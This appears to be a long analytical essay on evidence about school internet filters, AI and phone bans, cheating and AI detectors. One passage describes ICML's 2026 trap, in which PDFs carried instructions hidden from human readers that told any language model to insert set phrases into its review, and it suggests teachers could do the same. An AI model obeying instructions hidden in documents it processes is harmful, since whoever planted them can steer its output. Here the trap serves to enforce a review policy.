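Przybylski and Nash wanted the number to be below 10, a standard they took from medicine. That seems strict for a filter, because a school or internet company that already runs one can cover another user at little extra cost. Whether 15 is a good result depends more on how much harm the images do and how much useful material the filter blocks.

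Filtering also explained less than 0.5% of the variation in exposure. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography* (2018), attributed more than 99.5% of whether a young person saw sexual material to other factors. Both figures come from squaring the correlation between filtering and exposure, 0.069. They make the difference in exposure sound negligible, but in the same data adolescents with filters were 29% less likely than those without to have seen any of the images. A parent would probably find the 29% figure more useful, provided that the filters caused the difference.

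Przybylski and Nash preregistered the second study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and their caregivers about the previous six months. This time 39.4% of adolescents with filters at home had seen sexual images, compared with 39.1% of those without. Adolescents in filtered homes were about twice as likely to have seen violent pornography (13.6% against 7.0%).

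The British study's sample is too small to support Przybylski and Nash's claim of "conclusive evidence" that filters did not work. Its margin of error allows for anything from a fall in exposure of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 6.5. The study therefore rules out the fall of at least 10 points they were hoping for, but not a fall of 5 points, which would spare one adolescent for every 20 households.

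### What the home studies leave open

Neither study assigned filters at random, so families with filters may have differed from those without in other ways. Age differences, for example, make filters look more effective than they are. In the European survey, 29% of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, but only 15% of parents of 16-year-olds did. The older group was also nearly five times as likely to have seen sexual images. If the survey had equal numbers at each age, these patterns would produce a gap of about 3 points between filtered and unfiltered homes even if filters did nothing. That is almost half of the observed gap of 6.7 points. Subtracting it would raise the number needed to filter from 15 to about 28.

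Other differences make filters look worse. Anxious parents may be more likely to install one, and some do so after finding something on a child's phone. This could explain why more violent pornography was reported in British homes with filters. That explanation is more plausible than the idea that filters lead teenagers to look for it, although the study's data can't rule out either.

Both surveys also asked about images seen anywhere online, including on a friend's phone. This is the right question for safety, since an image can harm a viewer on any device. But a filter could work perfectly on the devices it covers and still make no visible difference in the results.

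Przybylski and Nash's earlier study, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), covered a wider range of bad experiences, using interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. About one in seven adolescents reported at least one of seven unpleasant experiences in the past year. Adolescents in homes with filters were no less likely to report any of the seven, and were somewhat more likely to have felt pressure to share photos or personal information.

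The study is weak evidence about pornography. Only 115 of the parents said they used a filter provided by their internet company, and 123 didn't know whether they did. About ten of the adolescents, or 2%, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. The findings on other experiences, such as impersonation, stolen passwords and fraud, are more interesting. Other people did these things to the adolescents, often through services that a filter allows, so a web filter was unlikely to prevent them or to keep a family safe online in general.

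### Younger children and accidents

Defenders of filters can reply that these studies covered the wrong children. A 15-year-old who wants pornography will find it, but a filter might protect an eight-year-old who mistypes a search. The British study included only 14- and 15-year-olds, and neither it nor the European survey separated accidental from deliberate viewing. Turvey, McKay and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents' Exposure*, cite research in which the median age of first deliberate viewing was around 13 and most young people came across pornography by accident before they looked for it. They add that accidental viewing may do more harm because of the shock.

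American surveys from before smartphones support this reply. In a national survey of 800 households, 43% of young people aged 10 to 17 in homes with no protective software reported unwanted exposure to sexual material online, compared with 25% in homes with filtering, blocking or monitoring software. By the same calculation, that is one young person spared for every six households, which would have met the Oxford researchers' standard. Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between blocking, monitoring, and filtering software on the home computer*, recommended that caregivers of children aged 15 and under consider such software. But Finkelhor told Newswise, in *New research filtering and blocking software reduces exposure of youth* (2009), that exposure among those who had it was still "far from zero".

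*The exposure of youth to unwanted sexual material on the Internet* (Mitchell et al., 2003), based on an earlier survey, also found a modest reduction in unwanted exposure among young people with filters. It reported that a quarter of the young people who had come across sexual material by accident were very or extremely upset, while most had no negative reaction. If that proportion still held, filters would have to prevent about four accidental exposures to spare one child serious distress, so the number needed to filter would rise from six to about 23.

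These surveys have the same weakness as the Oxford studies, because families chose whether to filter. *Unwanted and wanted exposure to online pornography in a national sample* (Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2007) found that young people with filters were also less likely to look for pornography on purpose. Filters may discourage deliberate viewing, but families who install them may also supervise their children more closely or have children who are less interested.

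*Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025), conducted for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that 17% of 1,001 parents who used filters said their child had come across pornography by accident while the filter was on. The figure was 18% for parents whose youngest child was four to six. The survey didn't compare these families with unfiltered ones, so it can't show how many accidents the filters prevented. The parents' reports may also be unreliable, since 16% of those with a four- to six-year-old said the child could turn off or get around the software.

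The reply is therefore plausible but not well proven. The best evidence for it comes from a time when most children who went online at home used a desktop computer. A school laptop is closer to that desktop than to a teenager's phone, because the school controls the whole device and a young child has few other ways to get online during a lesson.

### Evidence from schools

The most detailed study of a school filter's results comes from Western Australia. In *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems*, Turner (2021) examined a high school's records of every web request made from August to December in both 2010 and 2011. After removing staff and automated traffic, he compared the remaining student requests, about 72 million, with the school's list of 1,393 forbidden sites.

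The filter refused every direct request for a site on its list, so it would have scored 100% on a test that made only direct requests. But 95% of the students in the 2010 records and 86% of those in the 2011 records still reached forbidden sites, because the filter allowed requests that went through a second server further along the network, which apparently had a different list.

These percentages probably aren't evidence of mass rule-breaking. In 2010, nearly every student sent more than 80% of their requests through the second server, including requests for permitted sites. Turner thought somebody had set up the school's computers this way and that most students didn't know they were bypassing anything. Many of the forbidden requests were automatic, because ordinary web pages load advertising and tracking services, which were among the most requested sites on the list. Facebook and YouTube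 were also near the top. The study therefore shows that access control failed at one school, but it can't show that students saw anything harmful.

The more worrying finding for safety is that nobody at the school noticed. A new employee also changed the filter's settings between the two periods, and the filter was ineffective for months until Turner pointed out the problem on a visit. Blocking the second server would have been a simple fix. A school that believes its filter is working may supervise students less closely, so a broken filter could leave them less safe than no filter would.

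Rothman and Adhia (2015) reported in *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence* that seven of 72 patients at a Boston hospital, about 10%, had watched pornography inside a public high school. The patients were 16 and 17 years old, and the hospital served mainly low-income families. The share among all students would probably be lower, because the study included only patients who had seen pornography at least twice in the past year. The researchers also didn't report whether the seven used school computers or phones, so the 10% can't be treated as the failure rate of school filters.

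Inspectors from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, visited 35 schools for *The safe use of new technologies* (2010). Thirteen had "locked down" systems, where staff had to unblock almost every site before a pupil could use it. "Managed" systems blocked fewer sites and relied more on pupils' judgement. Inspectors thought that locked-down systems kept pupils safe at school but left them "more vulnerable overall", because pupils had less practice at recognising and handling risk. They compared these pupils to a child who always crosses the road holding a parent's hand.

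All five schools that inspectors rated outstanding for online safety used managed systems. This would happen about one time in twelve if the ratings were unrelated to the type of system, so it is weak evidence on its own. The outstanding schools also trained all their staff and taught online safety across the curriculum, which may have mattered more than their filter settings. The ratings also took into account how well schools taught pupils to take responsibility, which favoured managed systems because they were designed for that purpose. Ofsted did not measure whether pupils from either kind of school came to less harm.

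Still, the inspectors described what a less restrictive system needs to be safe. Three primary schools, for example, gave pupils a cartoon character to cover the screen with if they found something unsuitable, so they could stop looking and tell an adult. Most of the incidents that schools discussed with inspectors involved instant messaging, and pupils at one secondary school said the incidents they knew of had usually begun outside school. As in the 2017 Oxford study, much of the trouble came from conversations, and many of the worries about chatbots also concern conversations.

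### Distressing and sexual conversations

CDT, which ran the survey of filter workarounds, also asked high school students about personal conversations with AI. *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools* (2025), a release carried by the Education Writers Association, gives the results for the 2024–25 school year. Of the students surveyed, 42% said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support, and 19% said they or a friend had used it for a romantic relationship.

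The words "or a friend" can make the figures much higher than the real rates. Suppose each student answered for herself and four friends, and the friends' behaviour was unrelated. If only 4% of students had had a romantic relationship with AI, about 19% would say yes. For mental health support, a real rate of about 10% would produce the 42%. The real rates could be higher, particularly if groups of friends behave alike. The figures also don't measure harm, and some students may have found the support useful.

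Some of these conversations happen on school systems. CDT's release says that 31% of students had talked to AI for personal reasons on a device, tool or piece of software from their school. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) gives the 31% as a share of only those students who had had personal conversations with AI. If so, about two-thirds of those students had never used school systems for them, and a school ban could not have blocked their conversations.

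CDT also found that students at schools that used AI heavily were more likely to report that they or a friend had turned to it for support, companionship or romance. Students may start using AI at school and then carry the habit into their personal lives, which would be a good argument for a ban. But these schools may also have more students who are enthusiastic about AI, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

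The number needed to filter has an equivalent for AI bans. Let h be the share of students who would have a harmful conversation in a year, and s the share of those conversations that would take place on school systems. As before, a fraction d of what the school blocks moves elsewhere, where it is r times as likely to do harm. Then, if each affected student has one such conversation:

number needed to block = 1 ÷ [h × s × (1 − r × d)]

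The inputs in this example are all guesses. Suppose h is 5%, s is 30%, d is 50%, and conversations elsewhere are no more dangerous. The school would then have to block AI for about 133 students to spare one of them. The number would rise to about 267 if conversations elsewhere were one and a half times as dangerous. If they were twice as dangerous, r would equal 1/d and blocking would have no benefit.

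The main reason r is larger than 1 is the loss of supervision. A school can monitor what students type on its devices, and an alert about self-harm could bring help quickly. But this supervision has serious faults. Elizabeth Laird of CDT told Michigan Public that monitoring software had caused false alarms and led to students' arrests. Only one in ten teachers told CDT they had received training or information on how to respond if AI use seemed to be harming a student. Parents may not be much better placed to notice a problem at home. In *Hand in Hand*, CDT's full report on the survey, 46% of parents said they had never had a back-and-forth conversation with AI.

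The case for a ban is stronger for young children, as it was for blocking pornography. A seven-year-old may start confiding in a chatbot that comes with her reading programme, but she is unlikely to start using another one at home if it is removed, so removing it should not reduce adult supervision much.

### Reliance on companion chatbots

Emotional reliance is a different kind of harm because it builds up over many conversations. In CDT's survey, 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion, and the same share said that they or a friend had used it to escape from real life. These figures don't measure dependence, since a student who tried a companion chatbot once out of curiosity would count the same as one who talks to it every night.

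A school ban applies only at school, while a student who relies on an AI companion probably talks to it mostly on her own phone, in the evenings and at weekends. She is also the student most likely to switch to that phone when the school blocks the companion. The ban may be better at preventing a habit than at ending one. A 13-year-old who would have tried a companion app on a dull afternoon in the library may never try it at home.

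New York's ban on companion chatbots applies in every grade but is much narrower than its general ban on AI. A district could adopt only the companion chatbot ban and still allow tools for writing or mathematics.

A school gives up much less with the narrow rule than with a blanket ban. Few lessons need an AI companion, so blocking the dedicated apps has little effect on schoolwork. The rule also leaves approved tools in use, along with whatever monitoring the school does. The students who lose most are those who would have found a companion comforting and have nobody else to talk to. New York City Public Schools says that only qualified staff may provide counselling, crisis intervention and therapeutic support. That restriction is reasonable where students can see a counsellor in practice.

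The narrow rule is also easier to get around without breaking any technical block, because a student can use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion by talking to it about her life. CDT asked about AI in general, so its figures may include many conversations of this kind. A web filter can block sites that advertise themselves as companions, but it can't stop a homework assistant from giving sympathetic replies. To enforce the rule inside an approved tool, a school would need the supplier to limit personal conversations and direct students to an adult when they need one.

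New York's approval process does not yet seem to cover this fully. Its standard review, ERMA, checks data privacy and security, and the district says it plans to add other areas, such as bias and educational effect. The NYC Mayor's Office says the five high school pilots also had to meet safety standards, but doesn't explain in its announcement how anyone tested the tools' replies to a distressed student. A district that relied on the narrow rule would need such tests far more than one that blocked everything.

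Schools would also have to rely partly on teaching. K-12 Dive reports that one mental health expert recommends schools explain that AI companions are not human and that students should take important problems to a trusted adult. Ofsted's inspectors would probably have approved of this advice, but there is no more measured evidence for it than there was for theirs.

### Confidential information

Leaks of confidential data through a chatbot often put someone other than the user at risk. A student may type in her own diagnosis or a friend's secret, but a teacher who pastes in a class list or disability plans can expose many children at once. Bans that cover only students, like those in New York and Los Angeles, therefore leave much of this risk in place.

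CDT found that teachers who relied more on AI for school work were more likely to say their school had suffered a large-scale data breach. This does not show that AI caused the breaches. Schools that use a lot of AI probably use a lot of other software too, and criminals can steal records from any of it. Teachers may also hear about a breach without learning how it happened.

Schools can reduce this risk through the tools they choose. New York requires staff to use products that have passed its privacy and security review. State law requires every supplier to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, and to explain what it collects and how it protects that information. These rules don't guarantee that data will stay safe, but they give the district some control over the supplier and a contract to enforce.

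If a ban pushes the same work onto a personal account, the district loses that control. It may not know which company received the information, so it could not ask the company to delete it or warn the families. Employers, some of which banned chatbots because of leaks, face the same problem. An employer can stop staff from pasting a customer list into a chatbot on a work computer, but it is much less likely to find out if someone retypes part of the list on her phone.

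This probably makes r higher for confidential data than for most other uses. A ban may well increase the risk of leaks when staff would otherwise have an approved tool under contract, but this is less likely when they would otherwise have only a consumer chatbot. New York's teachers, at least, can easily check on a staff website whether the district has approved a tool before they give it a child's records.

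## Whether bans protect honest work

Two decades of research on web filters contain very little about cheating. Researchers mostly studied what filters blocked and how users got around them, because CIPA had started disputes over both. Their work does suggest that a block can protect honest work done in class. If a student writes a paragraph on a locked-down school laptop during a lesson, her teacher can be fairly sure she wrote it herself. But the block doesn't cover homework, which she can do anywhere and on any device.

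For homework, then, a ban depends on students choosing to obey it.

### Telling people not to use AI

Crowd workers do small paid tasks on websites, so they have a strong reason to use a chatbot that can finish a task in seconds. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise research abstracts when no rule forbade it.

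A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested ways to stop crowd workers from using AI. They paid 720 workers on another site, Prolific, to summarise a medical abstract, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. They gave some groups no instruction about AI, asked others to use their own words, and told the rest not to use ChatGPT or other AI and that the researchers would be monitoring for it. They also made copying harder for some groups by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They then estimated how much AI each group had used, with a classifier trained to tell human summaries from AI ones.

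| Estimated AI use | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the three columns, the prohibition lowered estimated AI use from 24.4% to 18.6%, about a quarter. The gentler request made almost no difference. The obstacles worked slightly better than the prohibition. Averaged across the rows, the image lowered AI use from 26.7% to 19.1%, and disabling copy and paste lowered it to 19.7%. Combining the prohibition with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. The classifier probably mistook some human summaries for AI ones. If so, the real proportional falls were somewhat larger.

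The image would be a much weaker obstacle today because chatbots can read images. The prohibition is the part that applies to homework, and it did not stop most of the AI use even though the researchers had warned workers about monitoring.

The experiment also suggests that surveys can undercount AI use. The researchers asked workers whether they had used AI and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. Of the 31 workers who had left nearly certain signs of AI use, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, only 11 admitted it. A prohibition may make people even less candid. Among workers who faced no other obstacle to using AI, it cut the share who admitted doing so from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had only about 80 workers and admissions didn't fall this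 way where copy and paste was disabled. But if the same effect occurs in schools, surveys before and after a ban could show a large fall in AI use when little had changed.

### No-AI rules in peer review

Scientists who review papers have more to lose than crowd workers do. In late 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned its reviewers from using generative AI. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, two AACR staff members, Evanko and Di Natale, ran an AI detector on 29,544 sets of reviewer comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. The number flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban. It then rose again, averaging 87 a quarter in 2024 (348 in total), nearly twice the number just before the ban.

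Evanko and Di Natale describe the initial drop as more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26%. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group, so AI use might have risen faster without the rule. In 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviewer comments, compared with 23% of the abstracts that authors submitted. AACR lets authors use AI if they disclose it, so the ban could explain some of this gap, but reviews and abstracts are very different kinds of writing. Authors often ignored the disclosure rule too. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) cites a report in Nature that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use.

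For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a strict policy that forbade reviewers from using language models and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review. ICML got reviewers to agree to the rule beforehand, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the trap ICML then set. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Human readers couldn't see the instruction. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of drawing a given pair was below one in ten billion. A person also checked every review that contained the phrases.

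ICML found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 submitted papers, because 398 of the people caught were the designated reviewers for those papers. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance that even one review was wrongly flagged at 1 in 10,000.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but the rate of rule-breaking must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. If half of all reviews came under the strict policy, for example, the organisers caught about 2% of those. The trap also worked only on reviewers who gave a chatbot the PDF and copied its answer without much editing, and news of it was public for almost the whole review period. The 506 reviewers caught were therefore the careless ones, and nobody knows how many others broke the rule more carefully, so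 we can't tell from the count whether most reviewers obeyed.

ICML's *LLM Policy* adds that the conference used random assignment to compare outcomes under the two policies. The results could be more useful than the number of violations because they may show whether the ban changed the reviews. ICLR, another large AI conference, chose a disclosure rule for 2026 that lets authors and reviewers use language models if they say so and take responsibility for the result.

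### Courses that forbid AI

Bans look much more effective when researchers ask students what they would do. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont and found that 52.5% said they would be likely or extremely likely to use AI if it were unrestricted, compared with 13.3% if it were banned.

Middlebury has no college-wide AI policy, so the question was hypothetical. Each student also rated every policy, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Contractor and Reyes cite a Norwegian experiment that avoided this problem by showing each student only one policy. In that experiment, a ban lowered intended use by 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women. But both studies measured intentions, and saying in a survey that you would obey a rule is easier than obeying it when an assignment is due.

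*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) compared how students entered their code in two years of an introductory programming course at Utah State University. In autumn 2024 the instructor forbade AI on assignments. In autumn 2025 the same instructor allowed it, but students had to explain their code in a 15-minute interview after each weekly assignment. In the software logs, pasted text made up 61.0% of the characters under the ban and 68.1% after it ended.

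The researchers counted any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, which could include a student moving her own code around, so the 61% is not a cheating rate. The 7-point increase is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. The interviews may have held AI use down in 2025, while a year of better chatbots and changing habits probably pushed it up. Still, if the ban had kept nearly everyone away from AI, one might expect a larger jump when it ended.

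### Cheating before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was common among American high school students before chatbots arrived. Fortune (2026) cites research from 2020 in which 64% of 70,000 students admitted cheating on a test, 58% admitted plagiarism, and about 95% admitted some form of cheating.

Early surveys after ChatGPT's release found no surge in cheating. Spector (2023), in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, reported on Stanford research in which 60% to 70% of students had cheated in at least one way during the previous month, a share that had stayed level or fallen slightly. Challenge Success' *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) summarises a study of three high schools with data from before and after the release. Self-reported cheating was fairly stable overall, though some kinds changed. Its follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*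 (2026), covered 4,354 students in six high schools and again found that AI had not changed the pattern.

That follow-up appeared in February 2026, but it describes schools in about spring 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots have become much better since then, and students use them more. According to College Board's *New Research* (2025), the share of high school students using generative AI for schoolwork rose from 79% to 84% in the first half of 2025. So although the stable figures are good evidence that ChatGPT's arrival didn't immediately lead honest students to cheat, they can't tell us much about 2026.

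Newer data are concerning, but they don't measure the trend. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, found that 59% of American teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. A third thought it happened very or extremely often. These figures measure what teenagers believe about their schools, and a few notorious classmates could produce them. Only 10% said they did all or most of their own schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% said they did none of it that way. Two brothers interviewed by Education Next described a much bigger change, saying that most students at their school now cheat most of the time.

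Students may also be hiding their AI use. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist, told Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that about 60% of undergraduates in his survey admitted using AI, while nearly 90% said their peers used it. He thinks the true share is close to 90%. But people can overestimate what their friends do, and not every survey finds such a large gap. At Middlebury, students guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of the same students reported using AI at least occasionally.

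### AI use that students don't call cheating

Surveys about cheating and surveys about AI use measure different things. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and then writes her own answer will report using AI but probably not cheating, while one who copies from a friend will report only cheating. Total cheating could therefore stay level while AI use rises sharply, either because most of the new use is harmless or because students now cheat with chatbots instead of copying from friends.

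Many students distinguish between using AI for help and having it do the work. In the first Challenge Success study, most thought that having a chatbot write a whole paper should not be allowed, but many supported using one to get started or to explain a new idea. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) found something similar in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, a survey for the research organisation RAND. K-12 Dive reports that most students didn't consider brainstorming or looking up facts with AI to be cheating, but viewed getting answers directly differently. In the same survey, 63% of high school students used AI for homework, but only 7% said their school permitted it. Many of the rest may not have been breaking a rule, since only one in three middle and high school students knew of a schoolwide one.

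A blanket ban turns the student with the photosynthesis question into a rule-breaker even though the student's behavior hasn't changed, so a ban can increase the number of violations on the day it starts. If students think the rule is unreasonable, they may also stop seeing violations as dishonest. That would be a loss, because teachers need students to feel differently about asking AI for an explanation than about handing in an essay it wrote.

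Students appear to break such rules in large numbers. College Board reports that nearly 40% of high schools ban generative AI outright. If those schools have 40% of the students and 84% of all students use AI for schoolwork, then at least 24% of all students, or 60% of those under a ban, use it at a school that bans it. This minimum assumes that every student who avoids AI attends one of those schools. It also depends heavily on the survey used. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports a national survey in which 70% of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, which would lower the minimum to 25% of students under a ban. Pew's figure of 54% would lower it to zero.

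### How often an accusation is wrong

Many teachers enforce AI rules with detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a text. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 43% of teachers in grades 6 to 12 used detectors regularly.

The arithmetic is the same as for pages that a web filter blocks by mistake. Let f be the false positive rate, the share of honest work that the detector flags. Let s be its detection rate, the share of AI-written work it flags, and let p be the share of all work that is AI-written. If a teacher accuses everyone whose work is flagged, then:

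share of accusations that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]

Detectors vary too much for a single value of f to represent them all. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 0.22% of research abstracts written before ChatGPT, and 0.03% of reviewer comments. In a study of 14 detectors cited by Fortune, false positive rates varied by tool and reached 50%. About 20% of the AI-written texts in that study passed as human, so s was about 80%.

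Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays flags 80 of those. If its false positive rate is 0.22%, it also flags about 2 of the 900 honest ones, so about 2% of the accusations are wrong. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 honest essays, and 36% of the accusations are wrong.

| False positive rate | 1% of essays AI-written | 10% AI-written | 30% AI-written |
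|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 21% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 13% |
| 50% | 98% | 85% | 59% |

As with web filters, a larger share of an AI detector's flags are wrong when the thing it looks for is rare, so its flags become less trustworthy when most students obey the ban. Students who keep using AI may also learn to reword its output, so that the detector catches less of it and an even larger share of the flags are wrong.

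At 0.22%, the best false-flag rate in the table, an honest student who hands in 40 pieces of work in a year has about an 8% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In a school of 1,000 honest students, that would happen to more than 80. If the errors tend to fall on the same students, perhaps because of how they write, fewer students will be flagged but some will be flagged several times. The rate for teenagers' essays may also differ from the rate for cancer research.

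ICML solved much of this problem by hiding an instruction and looking for a response that an honest reviewer would almost never write. This method had a tiny false positive rate, but it missed anyone who took a little care. A teacher could hide a similar instruction in an assignment, though it would probably stop working once students heard about it. A detector's score alone is too weak to support a serious accusation, and is more useful as a reason to ask a student about her essay, as long as the teacher is prepared to believe the answer.

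### Supervision, interviews and redesigned assignments

Teachers can avoid much of the detection problem by watching students do the work. Imas used to assess almost his whole course through take-home work, including a midterm and short policy papers. He has dropped the papers and now gives midterms in class. Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed computer science instructors and concluded that switching to paper exams can protect integrity in the short term. But instructors said that policing AI use took extra work and that their relationships with students had got worse. Exams also can't replace every assignment, since students can't research a 20-page paper in an hour.

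Interviews let students do the work at home and then show that they understand it. At Utah State, the interviews counted for 70% of each assignment's grade and the code itself for 30%, so handing in a chatbot's program without understanding it earned little. Compared with students in the years when the instructor had banned AI, these students did about as well on supervised exams and spent as much time and typed as much on their assignments. In an end-of-course survey, 90% said the interviews had motivated them to understand their code, and 65% said the interviews had helped them avoid relying too much on AI.

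These results are encouraging, but the instructor also moved lectures to video that year, so the interviews may not be the only cause. Each round of interviews with the 96 students took 24 hours of staff time, split among the instructor and 11 trained teaching assistants. A high school teacher with 120 students and no assistants would need 30 hours per round. She could manage one interview per student each term, or interview a few students at random after each assignment. Random interviews might deter cheating almost as well if they counted for enough of the grade, but the Utah study didn't test them. Fowles and colleagues also cite work on two older problems with oral assessment, students' anxiety and examiners' bias.

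The evidence for redesigned assignments is thinner. Some instructors try to write tasks that a chatbot can't do, but these tend not to last because the next model may be able to do them. Others change what the course teaches. Fowles and colleagues describe an earlier programming course that taught students to work with AI and assessed whether they could follow and explain code. Those students did as well on such questions as students in a traditional course. Changing the course in this way can remove the reason for a ban, but only where the school is happy for students to produce the work with AI. It doesn't help a teacher who wants nine-year-olds to learn to write a paragraph themselves.

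### When a ban protects honest work

A ban can protect work that students do entirely under supervision, which is where filtering software helps most. If a class writes an essay on district Chromebooks, a block like the one in Los Angeles saves the teacher from watching 30 screens for chatbots. It works only if students' phones are out of reach and the school has also turned off any AI in the word processor and search engine. A block during the lesson would protect the essay just as well as an all-day ban.

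For work done at home, a ban protects integrity only as far as students accept it. Clear rules should help. Nearly a fifth of the Middlebury students found their courses' AI rules unclear, and Heather Schwartz, who co-wrote the RAND survey, told eSchool News (2026) that schools need to be "explicit about when and how AI can be used". A blanket ban has the advantage that "no AI" is easier to remember than a list of permitted uses. But it also forbids uses that most students consider honest, and the crowd workers' behaviour suggests that an instruction alone won't stop most people who find AI useful.

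Whether students obey a ban probably also depends on how much they gain by cheating and whether they think others cheat. Vox notes that students find cheating more acceptable when the work feels like busywork or when they believe everyone else cheats. Some Middlebury students called bans unfair because those who obey fall behind those who use AI secretly. A school that bans AI but still bases most of the grade on essays written at home gives an advantage to students who ignore the ban. It can reduce that unfairness by basing most of the grade on supervised work or interviews, so that homework done by a chatbot earns few marks.

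## What access restrictions do to learning

No study appears to isolate the effect of school web filters on attainment. Unfiltered schools are too rare for an easy comparison, and researchers who studied filters in use mostly counted blocked pages or forbidden requests, not exam results. The Markup reported complaints about blocked assignments, but these don't show how much less those students learn.

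The closest evidence comes from Portugal, where Belo, Ferreira and Telang (2010), in *Broadband in Schools*, combined national exam results with records of broadband use at every school. The later journal version, *Broadband in School*, concluded that average levels of broadband use lowered ninth-grade exam results by 0.78 standard deviations between 2005 and 2009. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.) Students did relatively better at schools that blocked sites such as YouTube.

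This result favours blocking, but only weakly. The schools chose whether to block YouTube, and those that did may also have been stricter about homework or behaviour. The 0.78 is also surprisingly large. The researchers used school-level data, so they may have measured the fall against the spread of school averages, which is much narrower than the spread of individual students' marks. If so, the typical student lost much less than the figure suggests.

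### What connecting schools did for test scores

A filter blocks part of the internet, so how much it harms learning depends on how much the internet was helping. E-rate, the subsidy that carries CIPA's filtering condition, gives some idea of that benefit. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement*, E-rate began paying out in 1998, offered up to $2.25 billion a year, and covered 20% to 90% of the cost of a connection, with the highest rates for schools with more poor students.

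Goolsbee and Guryan (2002), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, studied the E-rate subsidy in California using data from 1996–97 to 2000–01. As they explained in Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*, California had 13% of the country's public-school students and was the only state with comprehensive records of school internet access from before the subsidy. By the final year, the state had about 66% more classrooms online than it would have had without E-rate, but the extra connections had no measurable effect on any test score.

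North Carolina's results were similar. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, cites a study by Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten in which more E-rate money had "no real impact" on scores for the SAT, a college entrance exam.

If connecting a classroom to the internet added nothing to test scores, a filter that blocks a small part of the internet should not lower scores much. That inference is reasonable for California in 2000 but weaker now, because teachers assign much more work online and a blocked page can interrupt a lesson. An average effect of zero can also result from gains from useful sites offsetting losses from distracting ones, in which case a filter's effect depends on which sites it blocks. Reading and mathematics tests also don't measure whether students can research a question, which is what blocked sites most obviously make harder.

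### The first phone bans

Phone bans offer the strongest evidence that a restriction can help students learn, and researchers have studied their effect on attainment far more closely than the effect of filters. In the first quantitative study, from England in 2016, Beland and Murphy compared schools that restricted phones with schools that did not. They found higher exam scores mainly among low achievers and no effect on high achievers, according to The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit newsroom that covers education. They relied on school leaders' recollections of when each ban began, which are weak evidence of how many students actually put their phones away.

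Later results conflict. A Swedish study in 2020 found no benefit, and a Norwegian one found better grades only among girls. In Spain, Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella compared two regions that banned phones in 2015 with similar regions that did not. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the resulting gain in science as nearly a year of learning. That is far larger than any of the American estimates, but only two regions had the ban, so other changes there could explain part of the gain.

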